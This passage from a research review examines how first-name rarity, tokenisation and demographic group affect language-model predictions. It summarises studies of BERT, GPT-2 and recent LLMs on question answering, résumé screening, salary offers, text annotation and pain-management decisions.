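| Common and rare names | .013* | .022* | .012* |
| Common and rare men's names | .017* | .027* | .015 |
| Common and rare women's names | .009 | .016 | .010* |
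| Men's and women's names | .004 | −.002 | .007 |

Rare names therefore made the models less consistent but not measurably less accurate. This can happen when new errors are offset by new correct answers. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with 200 common names and 200 rare ones. With every common name, it gets the first question right and the second wrong. With the rare names, it does the same except that it gets the first question wrong ten times and the second right ten times. Accuracy is 50 percent for both sets, but agreement is 1 for the common names and about .90 for the rare ones.

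The effect is small. If 200 names are split 190, 8 and 2 among three answers, moving one name from the second answer to the first raises agreement by 1 percent, and moving two raises it by 2 percent. If agreement was around .9, differences of .012 to .022 correspond to moving one or two names in every 200.

Before fine-tuning, the measured differences were much larger, including a relative difference of .258 in BERT's error rate. The answer layer was still untrained at that stage, so its choices were arbitrary. The .258 difference suggests that BERT represented common and rare names differently, but it does not show that the model reasoned worse about either.

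Jeoung and colleagues conclude that name frequency has a direct effect on predictions, meaning one that does not pass through the pronouns in the question. They did not hold token count or demographic group fixed, so this direct effect still includes any effect of either. Their examples include common names such as Mary, Elizabeth, James and Robert, and rare ones such as Andrine, Leuven, Navajo and Windfield. They report that GPT-2's tokeniser splits the rare names into two or more pieces. Leuven is also a Belgian city, and Navajo is the name of a people and a language.

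It is also unclear which stage of training produced the effect. The most common tenth of names in the birth records make up 97 percent of the first-name mentions in Social IQa's training questions, so the common names were frequent in the fine-tuning data as well as in the original training text.

In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final embeddings of rare names were less similar to one another than those of common names were. Wolfe and Caliskan found that rare names had higher self-similarity, which compares one name with itself across sentences. Jeoung and colleagues describe comparing different names, so both results can hold if each rare name has a fairly fixed representation that is far from those of other rare names. That would also fit the lower agreement.

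### Crossing race, gender and token count

An and Rudinger held either demographic group or token count fixed while varying the other. They sorted names by four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and three token counts in BERT's tokeniser, and sampled up to 30 names for each of the 24 combinations. They found only 7 Asian men's names and 19 Asian women's names with three tokens, but 30 names for every other combination, for a total of 686.

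This design removes most of the correlation between group and token count because the sample has equal numbers of one-token and three-token names in nearly every group. Its 24 subgroups form 276 pairs, 72 of which differ in only one property.

To compare how a model treated the subgroups, An and Rudinger used SODAPOP, a method from their earlier work for finding biases without a prepared list of stereotypes. It starts with 50 Social IQa questions and uses RoBERTa to rewrite parts of the correct answers, producing wrong answers that contain many different words. This generated about 4.8 million questions, which the fine-tuned model then answered with a particular first name in the story.

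A word's success rate for a name is how often the model chooses a wrong answer containing that word when the question is about someone with that name. For Nichelle, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", a success rate of 3.35 percent (the paper prints 3.28). A name's success-rate vector consists of its success rates for 736 words.

A simple classifier then tests whether two subgroups have different profiles. It averages three randomly chosen vectors from each subgroup to get a centroid, and assigns every name to the subgroup with the nearer centroid. Suppose the vectors covered only two words and the centroids were (3.4, 1.1) and (2.9, 1.6). A name at (3.3, 1.2) is .14 from the first and .57 from the second, so the classifier assigns it to the first subgroup. An and Rudinger say accuracy should be close to .5 if the model treats the two subgroups alike.

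The chance level is a little higher, because the classifier also scores the names used to make the centroids. With 30 names in each subgroup, those are 6 of the 60. If it places all six correctly and is at chance on the rest, its expected accuracy is (6 + 27) ÷ 60, or .55. An and Rudinger's significance test allows for this by comparing the real grouping with random ones that have the same advantage. They shuffle the names between the two subgroups, repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times, and count how often a random grouping gives higher accuracy than the real one.

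For BERT, the classifier's accuracy was close to 1 for almost all pairs of name groups, with p-values below .001. It perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, so the difference cannot be due to token count. The model also treated one-token and three-token Black women's names differently, although race and gender were the same. Among single-token White names, the classifier separated men's from women's more than 80 percent of the time. One exception was single-token Asian names, which it could not separate by gender.

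The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were in the same direction but weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that different tokenisers, training methods or training texts may be the cause. Some subgroups were also much smaller for these models, with only eight single-token Hispanic women's names and nine Hispanic men's names. An and Rudinger analysed only one fine-tuned copy of each model, so the results do not show how much the profiles would change if the same model were trained again.

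An and Rudinger did not include frequency in their grid, so a difference between one-token and three-token names could be an effect of frequency. They counted occurrences of 608 names in Wikipedia and BookCorpus and found that single-token names were generally more frequent, while names with two or more tokens had similar, lower frequencies. Comparisons between two-token and three-token names are therefore more informative. The racial comparisons could also reflect frequency if single-token White names are more common in text than single-token Black names.

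Shared spelling could also explain some of the separation. If many names in one subgroup end in "isha" and many in another end in "ita", the model may give names within each subgroup similar profiles because they share tokens. Shared tokens cannot explain differences between single-token names, because each has its own embedding. The perfect separation of single-token Black and White women's names is therefore the study's best evidence for an effect of demographic group, though frequency could still contribute.

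Separability shows that a model treats two sets of names differently, but it doesn't show that the model treats either set worse. A fine-tuned model gives the same answer each time it sees the same question, so small, consistent differences across hundreds of words are enough for near-perfect classification. Those differences could be in words such as "violent" or in harmless words. To determine whether one group is worse off, researchers need to judge which wrong answers are harmful and measure how much more often the model chooses them for that group.

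*Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (An, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes this experiment, repeats the conclusion that demographic associations and tokenisation both contribute. The experiment supports this conclusion for BERT if "tokenisation" includes everything correlated with it, above all frequency. An and Rudinger also tried to remove the effect by retraining on questions with swapped names, but largely failed, which suggests that it came mostly from pre-training.

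### Popular names in small open models

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested newer models. They wrote 30 sentences with a gap, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked each model which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Each model gave 60,000 answers, making 300,000 in total.

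They then estimated how the name's popularity, gender, age and race affected the model's choice. The table shows their coefficients for popularity, in log-odds, and the corresponding odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means the model tended to prefer the more popular name.

| Model | Log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | .58 | 1.79 |
| Mistral 7B | .41 | 1.51 |
| Gemma 2 | .27 | 1.31 |
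| Qwen 2.5 7B | .18 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3 | .03 | 1.03 |

All five models tended to choose popular names, though Llama's tendency was very slight. The order of the names had a much larger effect, with the odds of choosing the first name between 2.5 and 22 times those of choosing the second.

The paper contains several inconsistencies. The abstract mentions six models, but the paper describes only five, and the sizes given for Llama and Gemma differ between the description and the results. The largest effect of popularity is reported as 3.20 times, which is correct if moving the popular name from first to second place counts as two steps and so doubles the coefficient. However, only some of the other coefficients are doubled in the text. The doubling changes the size of the reported effects but not their direction.

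Bhetwal and colleagues also plotted the average token count of names against how often the models chose them. They saw no clear trend and left token count out of the regression. The plot is weak evidence that token count has no effect. More popular names usually have fewer tokens, so a preference for popular names should have produced a downward trend unless the names varied too little or token count had an opposite effect. A regression that included both popularity and token count could have distinguished these explanations.

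All the names came from lists of the 500 most popular, so none was rare. The results compare common names with very common ones, and may not extend to a name that occurs a few hundred times in the training text. A preference for popular names is not necessarily a fault in this task, because if a sentence says only that somebody is filling out a tax form, the more popular name is the better guess. The test shows which name a model predicts, whereas most concerns about fairness are about how a model treats a person whose name it has been given.

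### Matched names with and without their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei came closest to isolating token count in recent models. They formed 200 pairs of names. In each pair, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 all encode one name as a single token and split the other into two or three. They matched the names in each pair on race, gender, length, number of Florida voters with that name and how strongly the name indicates its demographic group. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

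Each model read a short file about an applicant or patient, followed by "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei scored each name by multiplying the model's probabilities for a few relevant adjectives by weights and adding the results. For a job applicant, "competent" has a weight of 2.92 and "lacking" has −3.13. If these were the only two adjectives, a name with probabilities of .60 for "competent" and .40 for "lacking" would score .50, and shifting two percentage points from "competent" to "lacking" would lower the score to .38.

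The study took its main measurement at an inner layer, by converting the model's internal vector into word probabilities partway through the computation. On average across the three models, single-token names scored higher than multi-token names by .131 for a fellowship, .072 for a job and .051 for a loan. They also scored .059 higher for medical concern, where a higher score means the patient seems more unwell. All four differences were statistically significant, and the average difference was positive in each of the eight combinations of race and gender.

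Most of the effect came from one model. For the job applicant, the difference was .200 in Qwen, .013 in Llama and .004 in Ministral. The effect also depended on which layer was measured. A second experiment with eight models used a later layer of Qwen and a slightly different set of adjectives. Qwen's difference for medical concern rose from .170 to .984, and its difference for loans fell from .154 to −.070.

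Several of the differences reversed at the output. The table shows the results for single-token names minus those for split names in each of the eight models. An asterisk marks a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero.

| Model | Job, inner layer | Job, output | Fellowship, inner layer | Fellowship, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | .212* | −.069* | .271* | .085* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .015* | −.206* | .029* | −.109* |
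| Ministral 3 3B | .004 | −.067* | .016* | −.061* |
| Aya Expanse 8B | .494* | −.073* | .421* | −.128* |
| Gemma 3 1B | .000 | −.456* | .000 | −.268* |
| Gemma 3 4B | −.001* | −.454* | .115* | −.191* |
| OLMo 3 7B | .035* | −.231* | .151* | −.315* |
| Phi-4 | .301* | .012 | .461* | .054 |

In seven of the eight models, the most likely adjectives were less favourable to job applicants with single-token names than to those with split names. Nayeem and Rafiei emphasise the inner layers, where single-token names usually did better, and treat the reversal as a sign that later layers transform the information. People see only the output, and on this evidence splitting a name did not make these models describe a job applicant less favourably there. It often made the description slightly more favourable. For loans, the average output difference across the three main models favoured single-token names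 by .081, so the direction also depends on the task.

The matching does not fully separate token count from frequency either, because it uses numbers of voters rather than mentions in text. If two names have equally many voters but only one is a single token, that name probably occurs more often in text, perhaps because it is also a word, a surname or a famous person's name. Matching on voters therefore leaves the single-token name more frequent in most pairs. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they did not observe how often each name occurred in the training data, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of tokenisation.

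They also changed the models' internal vectors directly. They took a direction that runs from unfavourable to favourable adjectives, added it to the vector for one name and subtracted it from the vector for the other. This shifted the model's later choice between the two people in the expected way in all 200 pairs for Qwen and Llama and in 195 for Ministral. The result shows that the direction can influence a decision, but not that token count does. Testing token count would have required changing only the part of the vector that results from splitting the name into tokens.

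### The effect of having a token of one's own

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, separated the effects of tokenisation and frequency by using the cutoff that developers choose for a tokeniser's vocabulary size. If byte-pair encoding stops after 32,000 merges, the 32,000th string becomes a token and the 32,001st does not, although the two are almost equally common. Frequency changes only gradually around the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the model's behaviour there must be due to having a token. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

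Lesci and colleagues compared strings within 5,000 places of the vocabulary cutoff. They trained their own models because developers rarely publish which strings just missed it. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and those just outside had −10.60, so a string was about 18 times as probable if it had its own token. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference in log-probability was about 1, which made a string with its own token about 2.7 times as probable. The difference did not shrink as training continued. Strings with their own token also had more stable probabilities from one context to another.

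Token count therefore has its own effect, at least in small models, on how likely a model is to produce a name. A model that is less likely to write "Latisha" may still answer questions about someone named Latisha as well as it does about someone named Nancy.

Applying the method to existing names would be difficult because few lie near any cutoff. GPT-5's tokeniser has about 100,000 more entries than GPT-4's, but it encodes only 1,718 more names as single tokens in their usual mid-sentence form. At that rate, a window of 5,000 entries would contain about 86 names. An even split across eight combinations of race and gender would give about eleven names each, but there would probably be far fewer for Black women.

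### Measuring and changing frequency

OLMo is a family of models with public training data, so outsiders can count how often a name occurs in that data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) indexed a complete OLMo training collection of 7.4 trillion tokens and counted the mentions of 2,000 people, places and other entities. Researchers could count first names the same way, though they would still need to distinguish some names from identical surnames and ordinary words. Since OLMo 3 is one of the eight models in Nayeem and Rafiei's study, researchers could then match names for that model by how often they appear in the training data instead of by how many voters have them.

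Experiments on other kinds of words suggest that frequency still affects models released since 2024. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, asked models whether one statement follows from another. The models did better when the correct answer matched a frequency pattern, in which the statement that follows uses a more common verb. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 74.0 on questions that fitted the pattern and 61.7 on those that did not. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the scores to 85.2 and 62.5, which widened the gap. The pattern is partly legitimate, because whispering implies talking and general words such as "talk" are more common than specific ones such as "whisper", but a name has no such relationship to the right answer.

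A rare word can also lower a sentence's probability without affecting the model's judgement about the sentence. To account for this, *FreqBLiMP* (2026) puts rare words into pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks whether the model still gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Rare words made some grammatical contrasts harder for models, while performance on others, such as agreement, stayed stable or sometimes improved. A model may give any sentence about Andrine a lower probability than one about Mary, so a test of names should likewise compare a right and a wrong answer about Andrine.

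*Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested how models choose between names typical of different Chinese-speaking regions, then repeated the test with names of similar popularity. It also checked whether famous names distorted the results. Each question listed 20 names, so random choice would pick each one 5 percent of the time. Baichuan-2, a Chinese model, chose each of two well-known celebrity names less than 1 percent of the time, which suggests that frequent mention does not guarantee that a model will prefer a name.

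Matching is limited to existing names, but researchers can also change frequency themselves. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) invented 100 people and continued training several models on 4,000 sentences about them. It varied how often each person appeared with a particular institution, and the models later favoured the person who had appeared with it more often, even when that was the wrong answer. Each person had the same number of sentences, so the experiment tested the frequency of an association, not the rarity of a name. The same method would test rarity if it varied the number of sentences per person and kept their content the same.

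### A design that would separate the causes

No published experiment appears to vary group, frequency in text and token count independently in the same model. Invented names would make this possible, because researchers could assign all three properties at random. For example, 320 names could be divided equally among those appearing in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training sentences. Half the names would have their own token. Half would appear in sentences typical of writing about one group, and the rest in sentences typical of another. That gives 16 combinations with 20 names each, and requires about 890,000 sentences, a small amount by current standards.

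Random assignment would leave the three properties almost uncorrelated, which avoids the loss of precision described by the variance formula. It would also let researchers test whether the properties interact. Splitting a name into several tokens might help if the name is very rare, because training would barely have adjusted the embedding of a single token for it, but might do harm if the name is common. A regression with a single coefficient for token count would average these two effects and could show no effect.

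The training sentences should cover the same range of topics for every name, and spellings should be assigned to groups at random, because a model may infer ethnicity from a spelling it has never seen. The answers to the test questions should not depend on the name. Accuracy would show whether rare names cause more errors, agreement would show whether those errors are less consistent, and the content of the errors would show whether they follow a stereotype.

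Such an experiment would still leave out some of the associations that real names have, because a few thousand sentences cannot reproduce decades of writing about real people. And if researchers added the invented names by training an existing model further, that would not be the same as having the names in its original training text. A second study could therefore use real names in OLMo, matched on token count and on mentions in the training text, to see whether the differences between groups remain. If the two studies agreed, they would be much stronger evidence together than either alone.

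Tests of hiring decisions are rarely designed to separate rarity, token count and demographic group. For example, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names from a list that excludes names considered too rare. For each name, at least 90 percent of bearers belong to a single racial or ethnic group. This selection makes it easier to attribute a difference to race, but the test does not cover applicants with very rare names.

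## What happens when only the name changes in hiring, advice and medical tasks

Tests that do not separate the effect of race from that of a name's rarity still show how large the name effect is in practical decisions and whom it disadvantages. The direction of a gap sometimes makes one of the two explanations unlikely.

### Advice about a named person

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person in five situations: buying something from them, predicting a chess match, predicting an election, ranking a new athlete and making a salary offer. They wrote 42 prompts by varying each situation and using three levels of background information. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, ten for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender, which produced 168,000 responses. The first names were those that Gaddis's survey respondents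 had most consistently linked with one race. All the Black names had the surname Washington, and the White names had Becker.

The table shows the average opening offer, in dollars, that GPT-4 suggested a buyer make to the named seller.

| Item | Information in the prompt | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | None | 86 | 226 | 61 | 81 |
| | Description | 340 | 351 | 336 | 332 |
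| | Description and estimated value | 394 | 396 | 393 | 394 |
| Car | None | 16,375 | 19,165 | 16,444 | 18,270 |
| | Description | 8,149 | 8,408 | 8,202 | 7,990 |
| | Description and estimated value | 12,258 | 12,475 | 12,372 | 12,447 |
| House | None | 383,590 | 360,700 | 319,690 | 336,275 |
| | Description | 270,735 | 296,336 | 280,685 | 308,720 |
| | Description and estimated value | 449,375 | 449,750 | 449,450 | 449,600 |

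The largest relative gaps appeared when the prompt included no information about the item except who was selling it. Adding an estimated value nearly removed them, though for a Honda valued at $15,000 the average offer was still $146 lower for Black names, a statistically clear difference. Adding only a description shrank the gaps for the bicycle and the car, but for the house it opened a gap of about $27,000 in favour of White names. Some of these GPT-4 responses included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

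Black women's names had the worst average outcomes in every situation except sport, although not in every prompt. For example, when chess prompts described the player's skill, the main gap was by gender. GPT-4 gave men an average 85 percent chance of winning and women 79 percent, while Black names did slightly better than White ones. Salinas and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in five other models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

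The study did not control for name frequency, and Black names on its list such as Keyana and Tionna are much rarer than Emily and Sarah. Some of the gap could therefore come from rarity, or from the social class that the names suggest. But rarity does not easily explain the basketball prompts, where the Black names were just as rare and GPT-4 ranked players with those names higher, as a racial stereotype would predict. The model must have linked the names with race, though it may have done so partly through the surname.

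Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, asked Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-2 to predict how much of $10 one person would invest in another. The prompts identified both people only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Lopez and Mr. Tsosie. The surnames were common within each racial group and were those the model most clearly associated with that group. Phi-2 classed "Mr. Bean", but not "Ms. Bean", as White, presumably because of the television character. The versions trained to follow instructions refused to say what race a name suggested, but their predictions still varied with the names.

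Choosing common surnames reduces the problem of unfamiliar names but does not remove it. Begay, the top Native American surname on the list, had 17,553 bearers in the 2010 census, compared with 2.4 million for Smith.

### Choosing and paying job candidates

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B with more than 750,000 prompts. They used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. *Bias in the Tails* reused this list but gives the minimum racial share as 90 percent, whereas Nghiem and colleagues give it as 80 percent.

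In the hiring task, the model had to pick one of four candidates for a named occupation. The candidates were of the same gender, one from each racial or ethnic group, and the prompt described them as having similar education and experience. The table shows how many of the 40 occupations each group came first in, leaving out those where the choices did not differ significantly from chance.

| Model and candidates | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
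|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, men | 30 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, women | 35 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3, men | 18 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3, women | 29 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

When the list had eight candidates, one man and one woman from each group, White women came first in 28 occupations with GPT-3.5 and 26 with Llama 3. With GPT-3.5, Black men came first in only one occupation, rapper.

The salary task gave opposite results for some groups. Nghiem and colleagues took 560 real biographies from 28 occupations, removed names and gendered pronouns, and asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 what salary to offer a candidate with each of the 320 names. Both models offered Black men more on average than White men in 16 occupations, and less in one or two. GPT-3.5 offered White women less than White men in 19 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 16. Where men's and women's offers differed significantly, the average gap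 was 0.73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 1.17 percent for Llama 3. The gaps were wider without a biography. For surgeons, Llama 3's offers ranged from 10 percent below average for Black women to 13 percent above it for White men.

Nghiem and colleagues write that name popularity in the training data may explain some of these disparities, but they did not test this. The hiring task is especially open to this explanation because the candidates differ only in their names. Bhetwal and colleagues found that small models tend to choose the more popular of two names even when the choice has no consequences. A preference for common names could explain much of the advantage for White candidates, but not why White women came ahead of White men, since men's names are generally more frequent in training text.

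### Ranking résumés by similarity

A retrieval system screens applicants by converting the job description and each résumé into embeddings and ranking the résumés by their similarity to the job description, without asking a model for a decision. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models this way, using what HR Dive describes as 550 real résumés. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured White names 85 percent of the time and women's names 11 percent of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

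These percentages count statistical comparisons, not applicants. The study tested three models on nine occupations, giving 27 comparisons, and the two figures correspond to 23 and 3 of them. The direction was consistent, but the percentages don't measure how far an applicant would fall in the ranking because of a name.

Wilson and Caliskan also examined name frequency, which few such audits do. They found that both a name's frequency in text and the length of the résumé affected which résumés the models selected. Length may have mattered because a name makes up a larger share of a short résumé. Since name frequency affects selection, the racial gap cannot be attributed to race alone unless the names compared are equally common.

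### Résumé decisions from 2025 onwards

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with race and gender assigned at random. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower than comparable White men. At a fixed cut-off score, these gaps would change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they write that such biases could affect hundreds of thousands of workers.

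Random assignment rules out differences in qualifications, but the names still differ in frequency, so the experiment does not separate the effect of rarity from that of race. Rarity alone is still a hard way to explain the pattern, because Black women's names tend to be rarer than Black men's, and a penalty for rare names should therefore have hurt Black women most.

Other résumé experiments have found a different racial pattern. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured both women and non-White candidates. Gaebler and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text.

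Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models on the same task. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in first name and surname, which came from lists of distinctively Black and distinctively White names used in earlier experiments on employers. Each model had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer a telephone interview. The table shows the White callback rate minus the Black callback rate, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after correction for testing 14 models.

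| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61* |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04* |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01* |

The other two models, Claude 3 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model to favour men significantly, by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

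Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between generations of models, caused by post-training. The evidence for the older generation comes from a single 2023 model. Nghiem and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, preferred White names when it had to choose from a list, so the reversal does not extend to every task.

Average gaps this small can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15 percent). About 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant rejected because of their name still loses the interview. Gemma 4 gave different answers in only 547 pairs.

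Gao and colleagues did not control for name frequency either. Because every model saw names from the same lists, rarity alone cannot explain why the gap changed direction, but models could respond to rarity differently. Nayeem and Rafiei found that seven of eight recent models described job applicants slightly more favourably when the tokeniser split their names. If the Black names in Gao's experiment were split more often, some of their advantage in newer models could come from tokenisation rather than an adjustment for race. Counting the tokens in each name would easily show whether they were split more often.

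Adding a name to a résumé can change the score a model gives it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with otherwise identical nameless ones. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher when it had either a man's or a woman's name. A test that only compares names from different groups would miss a penalty or bonus that all the groups share.

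A recruiter often makes the final choice, but this may not remove the effect. The University of Washington describes a later experiment in which 528 people selected candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Their choices showed little bias when they had no recommendations, but reflected the system's bias when it gave them recommendations.

### Selection rates in employment law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. The audit compares the share of applicants selected from each group and divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool advances 60 percent of White applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is .75. The law sets no pass mark, but US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below .80 as a sign of adverse impact. Unlike a substitution test, which isolates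 the effect of the name, the audit measures the combined effect of everything in the applications. A tool that ignores names can still have a low ratio, because groups of applicants may differ in education, experience or address. A tool with a clear name effect can also have a high ratio if it selects most applicants. A gap of 2.12 points gives a ratio of about .97 if the callback rates are near 60 percent, but .70 if they are 5 and 7.12 percent.

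US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional and based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice hurts one group more without a sound justification. Salinas and colleagues consider name tests mainly relevant to disparate impact, because a test changes the name and not the person's race. On that view, even if the rarity of the names caused the whole gap, an employer could be liable if most of the people affected belonged to one group and the employer could not justify the practice.

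An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private lawsuits continue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes recruitment software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that few laws require audits of hiring systems.

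### Indian, Latino and Arabic names

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) combined 40 male and 40 female Indian first names with surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, and with other surnames. They asked four open models to score résumés with these names from 0 to 100 for 14 jobs. They found no statistically significant association between the type of surname and the score.

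Individual scores sometimes differed sharply between names. gpt-oss-120b gave a software résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to the protected group, and Pooja Duraisamy. After Roy and colleagues removed two required qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. On a legal résumé, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra instead favoured the protected group's surname, giving Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the gaps may be random variation. Repeating the same requests would show whether they persist.

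They also tested 400 first names from American lists, 40 for each gender in five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian. They found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nemotron. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Averaging the results of all four models would have made this look like a small bias they shared.

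Roy and colleagues did not match either set of names on frequency. When asked to invent people for various occupations, the models they tested took only 8 to 11 percent of the surnames from the protected groups, which make up about 29 percent of the population. The models may therefore be less familiar with those surnames, although this did not lower résumé scores on average. Earlier Indian studies that they cite disagree. One found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another found no significant effect in interview transcripts.

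In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) used one name for each of three origins: John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan. Four models scored applications for jobs, scholarships, loans and research funding from 0 to 10. The averages for the three names were 7.54, 7.61 and 7.63, and the differences were not significant. Replacing the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador with MIT raised the score by 0.30 points.

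The conclusion that training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name is too broad for a test of only three names. John Smith is also one of the most common names in English, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a name's origin from that of its familiarity. Still, the data make a penalty for the Latino and Arabic names tested unlikely in these tasks.

### Users' names and text annotation

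A name can also affect an answer when it belongs to the person asking. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) studied this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using real ChatGPT conversations. They generated answers to the same requests with different user names and had another language model compare the answers. The study covered two genders, four racial groups and 66 tasks.

OpenAI's main measure counts only the differences that the comparing model judged to reflect a harmful stereotype about the group. Two replies to the same request will nearly always be worded differently, and most differences harm nobody. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE", and an older model assumed early childhood education when the user was named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering when the user was named William. OpenAI reported that less than 1 percent of name-based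 differences reflected a harmful stereotype, and that the rate was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing stories.

This measure would miss less accurate or less consistent answers for rare names, which are a disadvantage even if they involve no stereotype. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between groups, but the study did not separate common names from rare ones within each group.

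*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) examines how models label text about people who have no contact with them. Researchers use models to label large collections of text, and biased labels can distort their findings. The study inserted names into 211 short biographies, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them, and compared each minority name with a White name of the same gender. It concludes that the models reproduced racial stereotypes.

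It used 20 men's and 20 women's names for each of five groups. From the 1,000 most frequent names in each group, it chose those that a text-embedding model associated most distinctively with the group. This method doesn't depend on how survey respondents perceive names, but it favours names with strong associations and may exaggerate the average effect. Starting from the most frequent names excludes very unusual ones, but names from different groups can still differ in how common they are, because far fewer people have a small group's thousandth most common name than a large group's.

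### Pain and opioid decisions

Doctors in the United States have treated pain less fully in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn the same pattern. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested for this in two studies. Prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or signalled race through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid. Young and Matthews compared the answers for each group with those for White men on the same cases.

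The first study used four open models, six cases and two names for each of eight groups. It found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons. With so few cases, the opioid results were too imprecise to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

The second study added 50 cases written by a clinician, with ten names per group, and tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Of its 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below .05, but none survived correction across the whole study. The largest difference in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points. For opioid decisions on those cases, the results ruled out gaps larger than about 16 percentage points, but smaller gaps could still matter to patients. Six differences survived a weaker correction within a single model, and all favoured Black patients in prompts that stated race outright rather than signalling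 it with a name.

The first study avoided a false finding by using two names per group. The model Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but almost all of this difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The average difference was 0.13 points when the reference was Greg Baker and 0.01 when it was Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, Gemma 3 would have appeared to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's.

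Young and Matthews did not control for name frequency. This would matter more if they had found a gap between groups, which could have been due to either race or rarity. They found none, though the effects of race and rarity could have offset each other. They also took their ten names per group from Tzioumis's mortgage list, so the finding does not extend to patients with very unusual names.

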